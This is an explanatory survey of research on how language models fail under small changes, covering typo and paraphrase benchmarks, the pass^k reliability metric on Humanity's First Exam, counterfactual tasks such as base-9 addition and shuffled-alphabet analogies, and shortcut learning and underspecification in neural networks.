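GPT-4 almost always got version 3 wrong and version 4 right. The two versions differ only in that the brothers and sisters have swapped places. The researchers ran each version 60 times, so the standard error of each success rate is at most about 6.5 percentage points, far too small to account for the difference. The large differences between versions remained both with prompts to think carefully and with prompts to give only the final number.

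GPT-4's failure on version 3 is a clear case of brittleness because the model could solve version 4. Many smaller models failed on every version, so they couldn't do the task at all.

The researchers also tested whether the models lacked some simpler skill that the problem requires. They kept the story but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question also has the answer M + 1, and solving it requires recognizing that Alice is a girl and adding her to her sisters. The models handled all three questions. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in working out who the brother's sisters are, and it was severe only with some numbers.

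Nezhurina and colleagues found that taking a model's most frequent answer over many attempts, a common remedy for unreliable answers, would not have helped on the hard versions because that answer was wrong. They concluded that the models generalised poorly, but did not conclude that the models were unable to reason. When a model did reach the right answer, its written reasoning was usually correct too.

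DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before answering, also did much better on some versions of the problem than on others. All of these models are now several generations old. The experiment still shows that a model can score high on standard tests and fail a much simpler problem, but we can't estimate from a single problem how often such failures happened.

### Typos, spaces and paraphrases

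Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in eight widely used tests of general knowledge, science, logic, mathematics and programming. They made four kinds of change. They damaged the words with typos, missing small words, or words split or run together; padded the prompt with extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines; added context, such as an emotional phrase or a description of who is asking; or paraphrased the question. To check that the answers had not changed, the researchers had a language model judge samples of every kind of change and three experts label samples of the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, all the crucial information was still there.

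The table shows how much accuracy four of the eight models lost on the six multiple-choice tests. Each figure is based on the most harmful change of its kind.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49% | 1.87% | 1.56% | 0.38% | 2.58% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32% | 0.77% | 4.75% | 5.66% | 5.13% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.49% | 6.65% | 1.88% | 0.88% | 4.23% |
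| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.42% | 21.61% | 14.78% | 0.00% | 11.45% |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. The effect may have been small because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's phrasing may be easier for other language models than human phrasing. Damaged words, however, hurt every model, including the largest.

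The researchers correctly concluded that larger models also have the problem, but its size varies a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5's average loss was less than a quarter of the smallest Llama model's. The figures use the worst change in each group, so they are higher than the loss from a typical change.

The models also weren't tested at their best. On the multiple-choice tests, they had to reply with the letter of an answer, and GPT-5 used its lowest reasoning setting. Models that reason before answering might notice a typo and correct for it, as people often do.

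Brittlebench also measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the way questions are put. Suppose that p is the share of a question's versions that a model answers correctly. The researchers split the total variation into two parts:

- V_item is the variance of p from one question to another. It is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong.
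- V_prompt is the average of p(1 − p) over all questions. It is large when the model's answer to the same question is right in some versions and wrong in others.

The brittleness score is V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt). Two models can each answer half of all versions correctly and still have different scores. If the first gets every version of half the questions right and every version of the others wrong, its score is 0. If the second gets half the versions of every question right, its success depends on the wording, and its score is 1.

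For some models, V_prompt made up as much as half of the total. This is an upper limit on the effect of the wording, because the researchers ran each version only once, and some answers might have changed between two runs of the same prompt. Such a score can also be high for a model that makes very few errors, if those errors depend on the wording, so it is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

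A single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Small differences between models on a leaderboard may therefore depend on formatting details unrelated to the skill being tested.

### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google published on November 24, 2026, is the broadest recent test of whether models can do easy things consistently. In it, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests measure the hardest problem a model can solve and hide how often it fails at simple ones.

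Two measures capture this difference. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a particular problem, and its tries are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model answers a problem correctly 80% of the time, then over four independent tries the chance that at least one answer is right (pass@4) is over 99%, and the chance that all four are right (pass^4) is 41%. Pass@k is appropriate when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, for example by running a computer program's tests, while pass^k matters more when nobody will check.

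The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question, called the seed, and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. One seed shows a neon sign, and the task is to name the colour of the third letter in each word. Another shows several coffee mugs, and the task is to count the front ones that are not steaming. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with pictures and 228 with only text. The text prompts include simple arithmetic, applying a fixed rule to symbols, and following instructions that go against a model's usual way of answering. Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train models on them.

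A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are right, four for each of the four prompts. Faisal reports that the researchers in fact collected six answers to each prompt, without web search or code. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six answers is to calculate the share of the 15 possible sets of four that contain no error. With this estimate, a single wrong answer in an otherwise perfect family would leave only five of that prompt's 15 sets free of errors, and the model would lose two-thirds of the credit for that family.

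The top five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient version of the family score, which requires at least one success in four tries. On the strict version, family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, and Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

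A fall from about 97% to 85.8% looks like a serious loss of reliability, but some fall is inevitable when one error in 16 answers is enough to fail. The useful comparison is with the score that independent errors would produce:

| | Single try | Four answers, independent errors | Sixteen answers, independent errors | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five models | about 97% | 89% | 61% | 85.8% |
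| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91% | 70% | 92.4% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors had been independent across all 16 answers, so the errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. If the top five models' 3% error rate is spread over the roughly 14% of families they failed, about a fifth of their answers in those families were wrong. They were almost always right on the other families.

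The pattern of failures suggests that a model has particular weak spots, where it usually succeeds but fails fairly often. If the slips were scattered at random over all the questions, they would resemble lapses of attention, and the model would be slightly unreliable at everything.

The family score can't show what triggers those failures, because it combines inconsistency across repeated tries at the same prompt with brittleness, where a model answers one prompt reliably but fails on a variant. Separating them would require comparing how much a model's success varies between tries at one prompt with how much it varies between the four prompts of a family.

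### How the questions were chosen

The results also depend on the choice of seeds. Kelly and colleagues used failures that people had shared on social media to decide which basic skills to cover. They wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and a small, fast Gemini model. They kept a question only if one of these models got it wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and relatable to ordinary people, and that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd.

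The exam therefore can't show how often models fail on simple questions in general. It excludes questions that all five models answered correctly every time, which may be the great majority of simple questions. A model that fails 3% of the exam's prompts presumably fails a much smaller share of the simple questions people ask.

However, the filter was less strict than it may sound. If each of the five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on any one try, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 independent tries, and one error was enough for the question to qualify. GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models were also not among the five, so the researchers did not select questions to defeat those models in particular. The exam is meant to find weak spots and follow them over time, and this kind of selection is reasonable for that purpose.

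The models' 85.8% should be compared with actual human scores, which also fall short of 100%. Faisal reports that at least three out of four people answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that these people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models score higher than that on a single attempt, even though the questions were chosen because models had failed them and most people had not. The comparison is rough because the human average appears to cover only the seeds, while the models' scores also cover the variants.

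If a person got 90.8% of answers right and their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors would surely cluster in certain families too, so their real score would be higher. A fair human test is hard to design, because someone who sees the same question four times will remember their first answer, whereas a model starts afresh on each try. An average from single attempts at the seeds can't show whether people who get one version of a question right would also get the others right.

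The exam shows the type of error much more clearly. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included a picture. According to Rojas, these mistakes included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). More reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Most of these errors are therefore poor evidence that the models don't understand the question. A model may understand what it means to count mugs without steam and still misjudge which mugs are steaming.

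### Failing from the start

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) gives an example of plain inability. It introduces ActiveVision, a visual test made up of 17 kinds of task that people can't do at a glance. One task is to follow a tangled rope and list the labelled points along it. Others are to count separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph or to find every piece of fabric that matches a given outline. A program generates the exact shapes and the correct answer, and an image model then turns the drawing into something like a photograph.

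GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the 85 items, the best score of the models tested, but got none right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%, with scores between 94.1% and 97.6%. That is a small sample, but scores this high leave little doubt that the pictures were clear and the answer key was sound.

The models had never mastered these tasks, so their failures are not brittleness. The failures are more direct evidence of a missing ability than a drop in score could be, but only of a specific ability. Zhang and colleagues call it active observation, which means returning to an image repeatedly to look for details as one's reasoning develops. A model typically converts a picture into a fixed series of numerical codes once, before it begins to answer. It can in principle still attend to different parts of that series later, but the scores suggest that these models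 did this poorly.

Letting the models write and run their own image-analysis programs raised their scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%. The programs helped most on tasks that had a reliable method. Following a path remained difficult, and the models often failed to detect when a program had gone wrong. More reasoning without such tools barely helped. All of these scores come from models older than the leaders in Humanity's First Exam, so they record performance in mid-2026 and don't measure what the newest systems can do.

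The two exams may still reveal related weaknesses, since following paths and counting objects cause trouble in both. A model with weak visual perception may read one picture correctly and fail on another that looks just as easy to us, because the second has more overlap or less contrast. A change that seems irrelevant to us may then make the task harder for the model, enough to exceed its limited ability.

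## Do language models fail when the rules of a familiar task are changed?

Language models from 2023 and 2024 lost much of their accuracy when one rule of a familiar task changed, often even when they could apply the new rule in a simpler case. By late 2026, the best model in one such test made almost no errors, but others still made many. Changing a rule is a stricter test than changing names or numbers because it makes the familiar answer wrong. A model fails if it has only memorized answers or if its method works only under the usual rule.

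### Addition in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so we carry when a column reaches nine. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, also nine, so the answer is 100. Someone who understands column addition can work this out by changing only when they carry, but someone who has just memorised base-10 sums can't.

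Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned this idea into a general method. They treat a task as a function that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w:

y = f_w(x)

For addition, the conditions w include the base, so f_10(27, 62) = 89 and f_9(27, 62) = 100. Ordinary tests use new inputs under the same conditions, while a counterfactual task changes the conditions. If the two versions are equally hard, a model with a general method should do about as well on both, and any drop shows how much its skill depends on the usual conditions. The new conditions may just be less common, like base 9, which appears in textbooks but far less often than base 10.

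A model might also fail because it ignored or misread the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave the models a much simpler question under the same rule. In base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that understood the rule would answer that 30 comes after 28.

### GPT-4 under changed rules

Wu and colleagues tested four models on 11 tasks. These are the results on six of the tasks for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

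| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Simple check of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set of three cards | One matching rule is reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
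| Naming a note in a famous melody | The melody is in another key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

With the knights and bishops swapped, GPT-4 was barely better than guessing at judging whether chess openings were legal. Half of them were, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 always correctly identified where the swapped pieces stood, so misreading the rule can't explain this failure, though it may explain some of the errors in base 9.

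GPT-4 also did better under altered rules that are common in its training text. In bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, it scored 60.2% and 74.0%, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. When finding chords on a retuned guitar, it did best with a tuning that many guitarists use. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation.

But GPT-4 improved greatly when the prompt included worked examples. With 16 examples, its accuracy at base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasised the remaining gap, but it is at least as important that most of the gap closed without any change to the model's weights. GPT-4 could do most of these additions, but it usually failed when given only the rule.

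The changed tasks may have been somewhat harder inherently. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and a musician who knows a tune in one key may have to recall it in that key and then convert each note. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, so their study can't show how much worse people would have done on the changed tasks. They suspected that people would also do worse under time pressure, but would cope given enough time to think.

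They concluded that GPT-4 both reasoned and recited. It usually scored above chance under the new rules, and it tended to do better on a changed task when it was good at the original. This conclusion is more moderate than the drops in the table might suggest, but the effect of the worked examples supports it.

These results are more than three years old, and searches found no rerun of all 11 tasks on current models. The closest recent test of the addition task is in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested eight reasoning models with downloadable weights on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, using numbers of one to ten digits. The base 7 prompts explained how to carry. Each model tried every problem 32 times, and a program checked the answers.

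All eight models solved every addition problem in base 10 at least once. On average, the models failed to solve 40% of base 7 multiplication problems in 32 tries, a larger share than in base 10. Some of the other failures were on problems that a model could solve, but not reliably. The smallest model got only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first try, but it solved 98% of them at least once in 32 tries. The weakness persists in smaller models, but none of the eight was among the leading models of late 2026, which may or may not share it.

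### A shuffled alphabet

The longest dispute about counterfactual tasks concerns a kind of puzzle made of letters:

a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 letter puzzles and other tests of analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, for example, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter of the first string was replaced by the next one in the alphabet. Without any practice, GPT-3 matched or beat the average of a group of university students on most types of problem. The psychologists concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

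However, the ordinary alphabet is very common in a model's training text, so GPT-3 may have relied on familiar sequences of letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with 28 alphabets in which two to 20 letters had changed places, and with alphabets of symbols that aren't letters. Each prompt printed the alphabet before the puzzle. If b and u have changed places, for example, the puzzle above begins a u c d → a u c e. The relation is still "replace the last letter with the next one", but the solver has to use the printed order.

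Lewis and Mitchell tested three GPT models and about 260 people. Some problems added complications, which they call generalisations. The second string might run backwards, for instance, or have every letter doubled. The scores below are averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

| Added complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
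| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3 nearly ties with people in the second row, but its score leaves out the symbol alphabets, which people found much harder.

On problems without complications, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. The pattern was weaker with one or two complications, although people's accuracy also dropped substantially on one-complication problems that used symbols instead of letters. With three complications, people and models did poorly with every alphabet, so their scores had little room to fall.

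### Is it analogy or counting that fails?

Webb and his colleagues replied to an earlier version of this study and to a similar critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They argued that a solver working with a shuffled alphabet has to find each letter's position by counting along the list, and that language models were known to count badly. A model might therefore identify the analogy but miscount the letters' positions.

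To test this, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. One problem used a shuffled alphabet that began x y l k w b f z t and later ran q a h v g m. The puzzle was:

q a h v → q a h m

k w b f → ?

GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the position of every letter, and worked out from the results that the last letter had moved two places along, from v to m. It then moved f two places along and gave the correct answer, k w b t. Nobody had told it to use a program or that positions mattered.

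With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems in which the letters were one step apart and 30 of 60 in which they were two steps apart. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of 196 people, who also found the two-step problems harder. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. GPT-4 did about as well with a new shuffled alphabet as with the first, so it can't simply have memorised the published problems.

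GPT-4's mistakes also fit the counting explanation. On one type of two-step problem, it got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it assumed that the gap between letters was one instead of using code to measure it. In the one it got right, it had measured the gap.

Other mistakes may have come from following a different rule that also fitted the example, rather than from a failure of reasoning. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the puzzle's alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. The two rules give different answers for the next string, and only one counts as correct. Of GPT-4's errors with code, 46% followed an alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

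This reply has two weaknesses. The first is that the experiment changed more than whether GPT-4 could run code. GPT-4 had to give only the answer when it couldn't run code, but it usually wrote out its reasoning at length when it could. Some of the improvement may have come from reasoning in words, and the experiment didn't test GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code.

The other is that the GPT models were generally accurate when Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came just before or after a given one in the new alphabets. If counting explains the failures, the models must have trouble looking up several letters within one problem, or looking beyond adjacent letters.

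Lewis and Mitchell's other tests provide evidence for both sides. They used three-by-three grids of digits, in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the missing entry. The gap is normally at the bottom right. When they moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine positions on a simple test grid. Webb and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this drop in accuracy, because the task involved no alphabet to count through. But when symbols replaced the digits in grids where order didn't matter, neither people nor GPT-4 did much worse. Unfamiliar symbols caused trouble mainly when the solver had to keep track of their order, as we would expect if the counting explanation were right.

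Lewis and Mitchell showed that these models, when they had to answer at once, could not handle simple letter puzzles as flexibly as people. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find and apply the relation in an unfamiliar alphabet once it had help. These findings are compatible. A model that knows the ordinary alphabet by heart can solve puzzles in it without looking up the letters' positions, so its success there did not reveal that it would struggle to look up positions in an unfamiliar alphabet.

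### The same alphabet in 2026

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' puzzles (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). Each model answered 600 one-step and 600 two-step problems, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the intended one.

| Model | One step apart | Two steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
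| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% on the two-step problems, so four of the five models did better and GLM-5.3 did much worse. GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have overtaken, improved when it reasoned for longer. At its low reasoning setting, it solved 89.33% of the one-step problems.

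The lower scores are partly due to one type of problem, in which the solver must replace a letter that is out of order. On the two-step version, Kimi-K3 got 48% right, GLM-5.3 got 7% and Qwen3.8-27B got 3%. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten problems of this type, and each of its answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. The newer models may have done the same, but Long and colleagues did not check their errors for this.

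Their study shows that a language model can now solve this task with a shuffled alphabet almost without error, which no model in the original dispute could do. It can't show whether shuffling the alphabet still makes the models it tested worse, because it has no scores for the ordinary alphabet. It also used only one shuffled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training. The study doesn't specify whether the models could run code.

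### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

Language models are even more likely to give the familiar answer when the changed task is a well-known puzzle. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let the player switch. Switching wins two times out of three because the player's first choice is wrong that often.

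In one altered version of the Monty Hall problem, the host reveals a goat before the player has picked anything. The player then picks one of the two closed doors and is offered the other. The host's choice no longer depends on the player's, so each closed door has an even chance and switching gains nothing. A model that recommends switching, with the usual explanation, has answered the original problem instead of the altered one. Users have shared many mistakes of this kind by earlier models, but the rate of such mistakes can't be determined from these examples. Fascendini and colleagues measured how often models fail on altered riddles. Nine models that solved most of the originals failed almost half of the altered versions when they answered without extended reasoning.

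The AI researcher François Chollet has claimed that developers patch such failures one by one. On this view, once a mistake becomes famous, the right answer enters the training data, and the next version of the model solves that puzzle without being any better at reading altered puzzles in general. If so, a model should do well on well-known altered puzzles and badly on new ones that are just as simple.

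Some of the evidence fits this view. The altered riddles were new, and the models did badly on them. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was much better at arithmetic in base 16 than in the rarer base 9, which shows that practice with a particular variation can help with that variation alone. Without access to the training data, outsiders usually can't tell whether a mistake was corrected by a patch for that case or by a general improvement in the model.

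Other evidence suggests that patching individual puzzles can't be the whole explanation. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam answered nearly all of its prompts correctly on a single try. Google had written new questions for the exam and kept most of them private, so developers could not have corrected those exact questions one at a time. They could still have made a broader repair by training their models on many examples of the same skills. The exam also does not consist mainly of altered puzzles.

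GPT-5.4's results with the shuffled alphabet support the same conclusion. Reasoning for longer cut its error rate on the one-step problems from about 11% to under 1%. A model that had simply stored the right answers should have had little need for the extra reasoning.

A related test uses surprising facts instead of altered rules. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked models about published research on the effects of real policies. One study found that parents picked up their children from daycare later after the daycare introduced fines for lateness. For eight such findings, models chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. GPT-4.1 was right 43.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 94.5%. Developers are unlikely to have found and corrected mistakes about these particular studies. But GPT-5.2 may have known the research better, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 64.8%,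 so the improvement varied widely between models.

Chollet's charge is therefore plausible for some famous puzzles, but it doesn't explain the broad gains on new questions well. A direct test would compare models' scores on well-known altered puzzles with their scores on equally hard private ones written after training ended. The riddle results come closest to this, but they don't include a matched set of altered riddles that were already famous.

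### Questions about a different world

Some questions change a fact about the world instead of the rules of a task. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The questions cover science and technology, history and society, and mixtures of these. The researchers took them from websites where people discuss imaginary scenarios, and kept only those with a clear changed premise and consequences that take several steps to work out.

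These questions have no single correct answer, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the explanations in two ways. For the process score, it broke each answer into a network of causes and effects and checked every link. If E is the number of causal links in an answer and S is the number that the answer's own text clearly supports, then

process score = S / E

For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rated the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it kept to the premise and covered the main consequences. The final score, on a scale of 0 to 100, is the average of the two scores.

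| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

The final scores are hard to compare with the percentages in the other tests, because a score of 65 doesn't mean that 35% of the answers were wrong. The process score reflects how clearly an answer connects its claims, not whether they are true. The grader's final scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans.

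WhatIfBench also can't measure how much the changed premise lowers scores, because it has no similar questions about the real world for comparison. Explaining how the actual spread of smartphones changed society is also difficult, and the same models might score no better on that. Wang and colleagues didn't report how well people would do on the benchmark.

Among answers that scored below 60, the share that drifted from the premise ranged from 14.5% for GPT-5.5 to 38.8% for Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Drifting from the premise is the failure most like giving the standard answer to an altered puzzle. Gaps in the causal explanation were more common for every model, affecting 49.3% to 70.3% of the weak answers. Most of the weak answers therefore kept to the new premise, but they often didn't properly explain what would follow from it.

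## Why do networks break under small changes, and what makes them break less?

Networks break under small changes partly because training stops correcting a network once it gets the training cases right, whatever rule it is using. Several rules may fit those cases, and some fail when the task changes slightly. Language models also tend to produce answers that are likely as text, even when the question calls for an unlikely one. If these explanations are right, networks should break less when their training cases exclude the wrong rules, or when a model works through a problem before answering. Both remedies help, sometimes a great deal, but neither has removed the problem.

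### Learning the wrong cue

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. Even a network with only two inputs, x1 and x2, and two weights, w1 and w2, can learn one. Its prediction is

prediction = w1·x1 + w2·x2

Suppose the right answer is always x1. In the training cases, x2 happens to be three times x1 every time, so the network sees pairs such as (1, 3) and (2, 6). It fits all of them perfectly whenever

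w1 + 3·w2 = 1

The intended solution is w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, which ignores x2. But w1 = 0 and w2 = 1/3, which ignores x1, fits just as well, and so do infinitely many mixtures of the two.

Training picks one of these solutions by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight to reduce the error, and changes it more if it affects the error more. Since x2 is three times as large as x1, each step changes w2 three times as much as w1. If both weights start at zero, w2 stays three times as large as w1, and the error reaches zero at w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that, for a similar model, gradient descent from zero selects the perfect fit with the smallest weights. The squares of the weights here add up to 0.1, compared with 1 for the intended solution.

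If x2 is now held at zero, the right answer is still x1 and the network still receives x1, but it predicts only 0.1·x1 because the other nine tenths came from x2. More training on the old kind of case would not help, because the error on those cases is already zero. Training on a single new case in which x2 is not three times x1, such as (1, 0), would be enough, because only the intended solution fits both that case and the others.

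In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) produced the same failure in a small image network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement, but no better than guessing when location no longer indicated the shape. It could have solved the training task using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures showed which rule the researchers intended.

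Large collections of real data contain shortcuts too. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, and networks trained on such photographs can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. The Pong agents that positioned their paddle by watching the opponent's had found a similar shortcut.

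Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a researcher's account of laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was puzzling because rats see colour poorly.

### Many solutions with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different solutions that do equally well on held-back cases. In the example with two inputs, the starting weights determine which solution training reaches. If w1 starts at 0.5 instead of zero, training ends at w1 = 0.55 and w2 = 0.15. With x2 held at zero, this network predicts 55% of the right value instead of 10%. Both networks are perfect whenever x2 is three times x1, so they would score the same on an ordinary test.

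To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on heavily corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

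| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical scores on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones.

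These differences are small next to the loss that all the copies shared. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by an average of 56 points, and a lucky seed reduced that drop by only a few points. The copies had the same design and training pictures, so they may have learned many of the same shortcuts. Heavy corruption also removes information that any viewer would need.

The random seed mattered more in a test of BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of it to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed with human ratings about equally well. But the versions differed in how strongly they relied on gender stereotypes, depending on the seed. To measure this, the researchers checked whether each version rated sentences about a profession as more similar to sentences about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the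 share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

Some shortcuts are harder to avoid because they raise the score on ordinary tests. One network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Because the ink reflected some of the doctors' judgement, a network that ignored it would have done worse on held-back photographs. Choosing among networks by their ordinary test score would therefore favour one that relied on the ink. When a task is merely underspecified, a better solution exists that scores just as well on the ordinary test, and the difficulty is getting training to find it.

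### The pull of likely answers

A language model's shortcuts are harder to identify because nobody can list all the cues in its training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the training task instead. They argued that a model that has learned to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

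One test used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task. In ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, a shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-shift sentence about something that was not exactly planned from the beginning, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English and resembles the right one in form.

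Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, helps to explain this pattern:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(answer) × P(question | answer)

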